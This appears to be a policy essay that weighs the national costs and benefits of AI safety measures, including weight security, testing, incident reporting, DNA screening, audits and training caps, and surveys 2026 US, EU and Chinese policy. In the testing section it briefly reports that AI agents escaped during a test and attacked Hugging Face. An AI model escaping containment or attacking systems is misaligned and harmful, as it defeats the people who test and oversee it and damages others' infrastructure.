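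National and global calculations differ most when a disaster happens mostly abroad. If terrorists used an American AI system to start an epidemic that killed 100 million people abroad and no Americans, the US calculation would include almost no loss beyond the damage to trade.

American voters are almost evenly divided over whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries (51 percent) or act independently (49 percent), according to a May 2026 poll reported in Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that most Americans wanted AI to slow down but also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Those views are compatible with testing and research, but much less so with the United States halting development alone.

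Nearly four-fifths of humanity lives outside the United States and China, mostly in countries with no company near the frontier of AI development. A global catastrophe would harm these countries too, but they have almost no frontier development to restrict. Restricting AI at home might reduce fraud or job losses, but it would not stop a system built elsewhere from escaping control.

Smaller countries could pay for safety research. For a country of 50 million people that values a life at half the American figure, a $10 billion contribution would have to lower the risk by about 0.003 percentage points to break even, roughly 14 times as much as for the United States. Olson noticed the same pattern in military alliances, where the member with the most at stake provides the protection and the smaller members, who receive it anyway, contribute less than their share. He called this the "exploitation"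 of the great by the small.

The pattern no longer holds if the largest country decides a measure is not worth its cost. Other countries would then gain by paying that country to adopt it. In the income-based row of the table, about $14 trillion of the $19 trillion benefit goes to people outside the United States. But each country would prefer that the others paid. A handful of large economies might be few enough to reach a bargain, though their voters might object to paying the country with the richest AI companies.

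## Which AI measures would pass a national test

A country acting alone can justify some AI measures far more easily than others. Governments have considered or adopted six kinds: protecting models from theft, testing them before release, reporting incidents, screening DNA orders, hiring independent auditors, and slowing or capping training. In the worked example, the death of every American was a loss of $4.8 quadrillion, so a measure breaks even if each $1 billion spent on it lowers that risk by about 1 in 4.8 million. Official cost figures are scarce, so the comparison relies on round assumptions for most of the six.

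### Protecting model weights from theft

A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that its developer sets during training. Someone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it and can usually remove its safeguards by retraining it.

Theft by a rival state would also shrink the leader's lead, and in Armstrong and colleagues' race model a smaller lead leaves less room for caution. This suggests that security is worth more when rivals do not restrain themselves.

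Much of the benefit of securing model weights stays within the country, because its developers keep what they paid to build. Developers therefore have their own reasons to pay for security, but they probably won't pay for enough, since a firm that loses its weights bears only part of the resulting harm.

Protecting model weights does less against criminals, who don't need to steal an American model if they can download one that is nearly as good. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "dangerous" Chinese models were already in use in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Protecting American weights helps against these attackers only to the extent that American models are better than the ones they can already get.

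Keeping out a foreign intelligence service costs more than keeping out ordinary hackers, and it slows research by limiting who can work with the weights. If American developers together spent an extra $1 billion a year for ten years, the $10 billion would break even if it cut the risk by 1 in 480,000. At ten times the cost, the required cut would still be only 1 in 48,000.

### Testing before release

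Testers look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, and for behaviour the developer did not intend. Their salaries and computing probably cost less than any delay to new models. Based on the earlier figure of $3.1 trillion for a one-year delay, which assumes that AI will eventually raise income by 10 percent, a month's delay costs about $260 billion and a week's about $60 billion. A month's delay would break even if it cut the risk by roughly 1 in 18,500, and a week's delay if it cut the risk by 1 in 80,000.

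The timing of tests therefore matters more than their price. Testers who work alongside the developer during training might add no delay, but an agency with a long queue could cause delays that cost the country more than the tests are worth.

Testing at release also misses some dangers. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped during a test. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, partly covers this gap by requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025).

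Testing AI models built at home reduces only the danger from those models, and it may not reduce the total danger at all if that depends on the least careful project anywhere. A country could also make foreign developers pass its tests before selling to its citizens. That would protect people from bad advice or fraud, but not from a system that escapes its developer's control abroad.

### Reporting incidents

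SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. Under an earlier version of the bill, the state's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that on eight staff and outside consultants (California Assembly Committee on Appropriations, 2025). The final version sent the reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead, but the Senate's analysis repeated the same figures.

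Those figures leave out what companies spend on compliance. If compliance brought the total to $20 million a year, ten years of reporting would cost $200 million and break even if it cut the risk by 1 in 24 million.

Reporting is harder to justify if it prevents only smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of an AI event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62 percent, or about 4 percent a year. Fifty American deaths, valued at $14.2 million each, would be a loss of $710 million. If every event were that small, the expected loss would be about $28 million a year. Reporting that costs $2 million a year would have to prevent 1 in 14 of these events to pay for itself, and at $20 million a year it would have to prevent 7 in 10. A reporting rule with heavy paperwork would therefore be justified only if the disasters were larger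 or if it also reduced catastrophic risk.

Incident reporting works mainly by letting companies and regulators learn from other people's mistakes. California will publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027, so foreign developers can learn from them too. If a rival country hides its own incidents, American firms still learn from the American reports, though less than they would if both countries shared.

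### Screening DNA orders

A screening rule requires companies that make custom DNA for laboratories to compare each order with the sequences of dangerous viruses and bacteria and to check who the customer is. An AI model might one day explain to a terrorist how to make a virus, but the terrorist would still need the DNA.

Screening is unusual among AI safety measures because it works whichever country's model gave the advice. But a buyer whom American companies refuse can try a foreign supplier that does not screen, or obtain a machine that makes DNA. A government could require laboratories at home to buy only from suppliers that screen, whether domestic or foreign, but an epidemic that started abroad would still reach its people.

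Shulman and Thornley use an estimate that Covid cost the United States $16 trillion. Screening that cost $100 million a year would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of an equally costly epidemic by 1 in 160,000. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely a deliberate epidemic on that scale is. If the chance were 1 in 1,000 a year, screening would have to prevent about 0.6 percent of such attacks.

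### Independent audits

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. From 2028, companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the company, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

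The auditor checks whether the company followed its own safety framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. An earlier version of California's bill also required audits, starting in 2030, but the final version did not.

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), published with the proposal for the EU's AI Act, put the cost of verifying compliance at 2 to 5 percent of investment in high-risk AI. If AI developers invested $100 billion a year and audits took 5 percent, the audits would cost $50 billion over ten years and would break even if they cut the risk by 1 in 96,000. But auditors mostly read documents and interview staff, and that work does not grow in proportion to spending on chips. A cost of $100 million a year for the whole industry seems more realistic, and the break-even cut would then be 1 in 4.8 million.

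An audit makes a model safer only if someone acts on the findings, but it can also help outsiders believe what a company reports. That could matter between countries. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that stops can end a race if its rival quickly sees that it has stopped. Illinois's audits were not designed to show rivals that a firm has stopped. China would need much better evidence than a redacted report on a company's procedures before it believed that American training had stopped.

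### Slowing or capping training

A halt is the hardest measure for one country to justify, because it delays AI's benefits and may not reduce the risk if rivals carry on. A cap on the computing used in training can be easier to justify. If the cap is above anything developers plan to use soon, it delays almost none of those benefits until they reach it. Until then, it also does nothing except give other governments time to adopt the same limit. California and Illinois have a threshold of 10^26 calculations, but they use it only to decide which developers must follow their rules, not to limit training.

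A proposed California ballot initiative would create a state commission that could delay increases in AI capability in limited circumstances. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises the state legislature on the budget, estimated that the initiative would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly covered by fees and penalties on AI companies.

That covers only the cost of running the commission. The analysts also wrote that companies might change their research and investment in California, with uncertain effects on tax revenue. They did not estimate the size of those effects or the value of benefits that people would receive late. If a company moved its training to Texas, California would lose revenue and its residents would be no safer. Countries face the same problem of leakage on a larger scale.

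### The measures side by side

The table assumes that annual costs continue for ten years, without discounting. The third column uses the most sceptical estimate in the earlier comparison, a 0.12 percent chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, and treats such a catastrophe as the death of every American. F marks an entry that is based on published figures for the measure itself, and J marks one that is based on judgement.

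| Measure | Cost | Share of the danger it must remove | Benefit to the country acting | If rivals do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting, state's cost only | $2 million a year (F) | 0.0003% | Home firms learn from mistakes (J) | Still works (J) |
| Incident reporting, with firms' costs | $20 million a year (J) | 0.003% | The same (J) | Still works (J) |
| Independent audits | $100 million a year (J) | 0.02% | Depends on who acts on the findings (J) | Still works at home (J) |
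| DNA screening | $100 million a year (J) | 0.02% | High, through fewer epidemics (J) | Works in part, if foreign suppliers don't screen (J) |
| Protecting weights | $1 billion a year (J) | 0.2% | High, by keeping the lead (J) | Worth more (J) |
| Testing that delays releases by a week | $60 billion once (J) | 1% | Safer home-built models (J) | Foreign models remain dangerous (J) |
| One-year halt | $3.1 trillion once (J) | 54% | Uncertain (J) | May remove nothing or add to the danger (J) |

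Only one of the costs is based on a published figure, and that figure covers a small part of the cost of reporting. The ranking is more reliable than the individual entries. Even if each measure costing $1 billion a year or less cost ten times as much, none would have to remove more than 2 percent of the danger to pass, whereas the halt has to remove more than half.

The last two rows depend heavily on how much AI will add to income. If AI would eventually double income instead of raising it by 10 percent, a week's delay would cost $600 billion, and testing would have to remove about 10 percent of the danger to justify that cost. On the sceptical estimate, the halt would cost more than its benefits were worth even if it removed all of the danger. A government that expects enormous gains from AI therefore has a strong reason to test without delaying releases.

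Even a cheap measure may achieve nothing. Audits may produce only paperwork, and reports may go unread. The measures also depend on each other. Tests are worth less if thieves can copy the model and remove its safeguards, and auditors can do little with a company that has not tested its models. Adding up the measures' separate benefits would therefore probably count some twice.

### What governments have calculated

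The European Commission estimated in 2021 that complying with its proposed AI Act would cost between €100 million and €500 million by 2025, or up to 4 or 5 percent of investment in high-risk AI. Verification would cost another 2 to 5 percent of that investment. If €500 million is 5 percent, verification would cost between €200 million and €500 million. The Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to be high-risk. Each member state might also need 1 to 25 full-time staff.

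The summary describes the benefits without quantifying them. Citizens would face lower risks to their safety and fundamental rights, and businesses would gain legal certainty and customers' trust. The 2021 proposal was mainly about particular uses of AI, and lawmakers later added duties for the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission's estimate therefore does not measure the cost of reducing catastrophic risk.

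The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the EU's AI Act, claimed that the Act would add 17 percent to all spending on AI and cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS (2021), a research institute that had worked on the study behind the 17 percent figure, replied that the main costs applied only to high-risk systems. The think tank's total was at least 60 times the Commission's highest figure for compliance costs, largely because it included systems that the main rules did not cover.

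In November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying these rules. Eunews (2025) reports that easier requirements for smaller firms, including lighter technical documentation, would save at least €225 million a year. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives a saving of up to €5 billion by 2029, but this is for a wider package that also covers data and cybersecurity rules (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

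The annual saving for smaller firms is larger than the European Commission's lowest 2021 estimate of the total cost of compliance. Possible explanations are that the final Act was more demanding than the proposal, that the AI industry grew faster than expected, or that one of the estimates is wrong. The Commission also justified the change by saying that delays in appointing national authorities and missing technical standards risked raising costs and slowing innovation.

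The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the changes took effect in July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The savings benefit businesses, but a full cost-benefit calculation would subtract any harm the original rules would have prevented in the meantime.

The Californian estimates cover state spending. Besides the $2 million a year for reporting, SB 53's analysts included $2.5 million to plan a public computing centre, and they noted unknown costs for courts and for protecting whistleblowers. They did not estimate companies' costs or the value of the harm avoided. A fiscal committee's job is to tell legislators how a bill will affect the budget, which is narrower than the job EPA had.

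SB 53 hints at how lawmakers compare deaths with money. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If the two thresholds are equally serious, one death is worth $20 million, about 40 percent more than the Department of Transportation's figure. But legislators may have just picked two round numbers.

Illinois makes large developers pay the state agency's administrative costs, so its law could cost taxpayers little but still impose costs on the country. New York's RAISE Act also covers large developers, caps penalties at $1 million per violation and is enforceable from January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Neither New York's penalties nor Illinois's fees measure the cost of compliance.

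None of these European or Californian estimates compares the cost of a measure with the value of avoiding a catastrophe, as EPA did for ozone. They do not show whether a US federal agency, or the Chinese or British government, has made such a comparison.

### What leading states have done alone

American states have mainly adopted the cheaper measures. California, New York and Illinois require safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that the three laws together work as a national standard. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law. Companies that want customers in these states must comply wherever they train their models, which limits leakage within the United States.

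SB 53's low cost may also mean that it has little effect. Its supporters argued that it required very little of large companies beyond what they already did voluntarily. If so, the law mostly stops companies from abandoning those practices, which could still matter if competition later gave them a reason to do so.

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force, so a company that finds it costly can withdraw, though companies may keep to it because they fear regulation or bad publicity.

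China has regulated its own companies where the harm falls mainly on people in China. Rules on AI services that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026, and ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable some of their humanlike agents, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026). The rules can protect Chinese users even if other countries don't adopt them. This shows that China will restrict profitable AI products at home, but not that it would restrict the training of its most capable models.

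The United States has been more willing to slow China's AI development than its own. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies can rent. These controls reduce US sales, and China has threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Their effect is uncertain, since China is building its own chips. According to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026), Bessent thought China was probably many years behind, while Trump warned that Chinese firms would make whatever the United States refused to sell.

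In the race models, a larger lead lowers the danger only if the leader uses it to be more careful. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On that view, the United States would protect its lead rather than use it to be more careful.

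### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China announced an AI dialogue after Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The official texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) are nearly identical, except that Washington calls the technology super intelligence and Beijing calls it AI. In both texts, the governments promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents.

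A channel like this costs very little and could prevent one country from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. It is useful only if each side answers and believes the other, so neither can get most of the benefit alone. Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. If China used these methods, Americans would also benefit from safer Chinese models, a gain that American testing alone cannot provide.

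Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A day later Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". "Problem is, it may be too super," he said of the technology. He did not say what the guardrails would be or when they would apply.

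The two positions can be compatible. A deal between the two countries that build most of the strongest models could remove much of the danger without a global treaty, and each could watch the other more easily than it could watch dozens of governments. Trump's resistance to rules may also mean weak guardrails.

Bessent described one firmer agreement, that no major military operation should start without human involvement. A country might want that rule for itself whatever its rival did, because its own AI system could start a war by mistake. The rule would be harder to keep if its rival came to believe that automated weapons could win before people had time to respond.

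None of these agreements limits how much computing power either country may use to train AI. The chip restrictions came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw them as a threat to the improvement in relations. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
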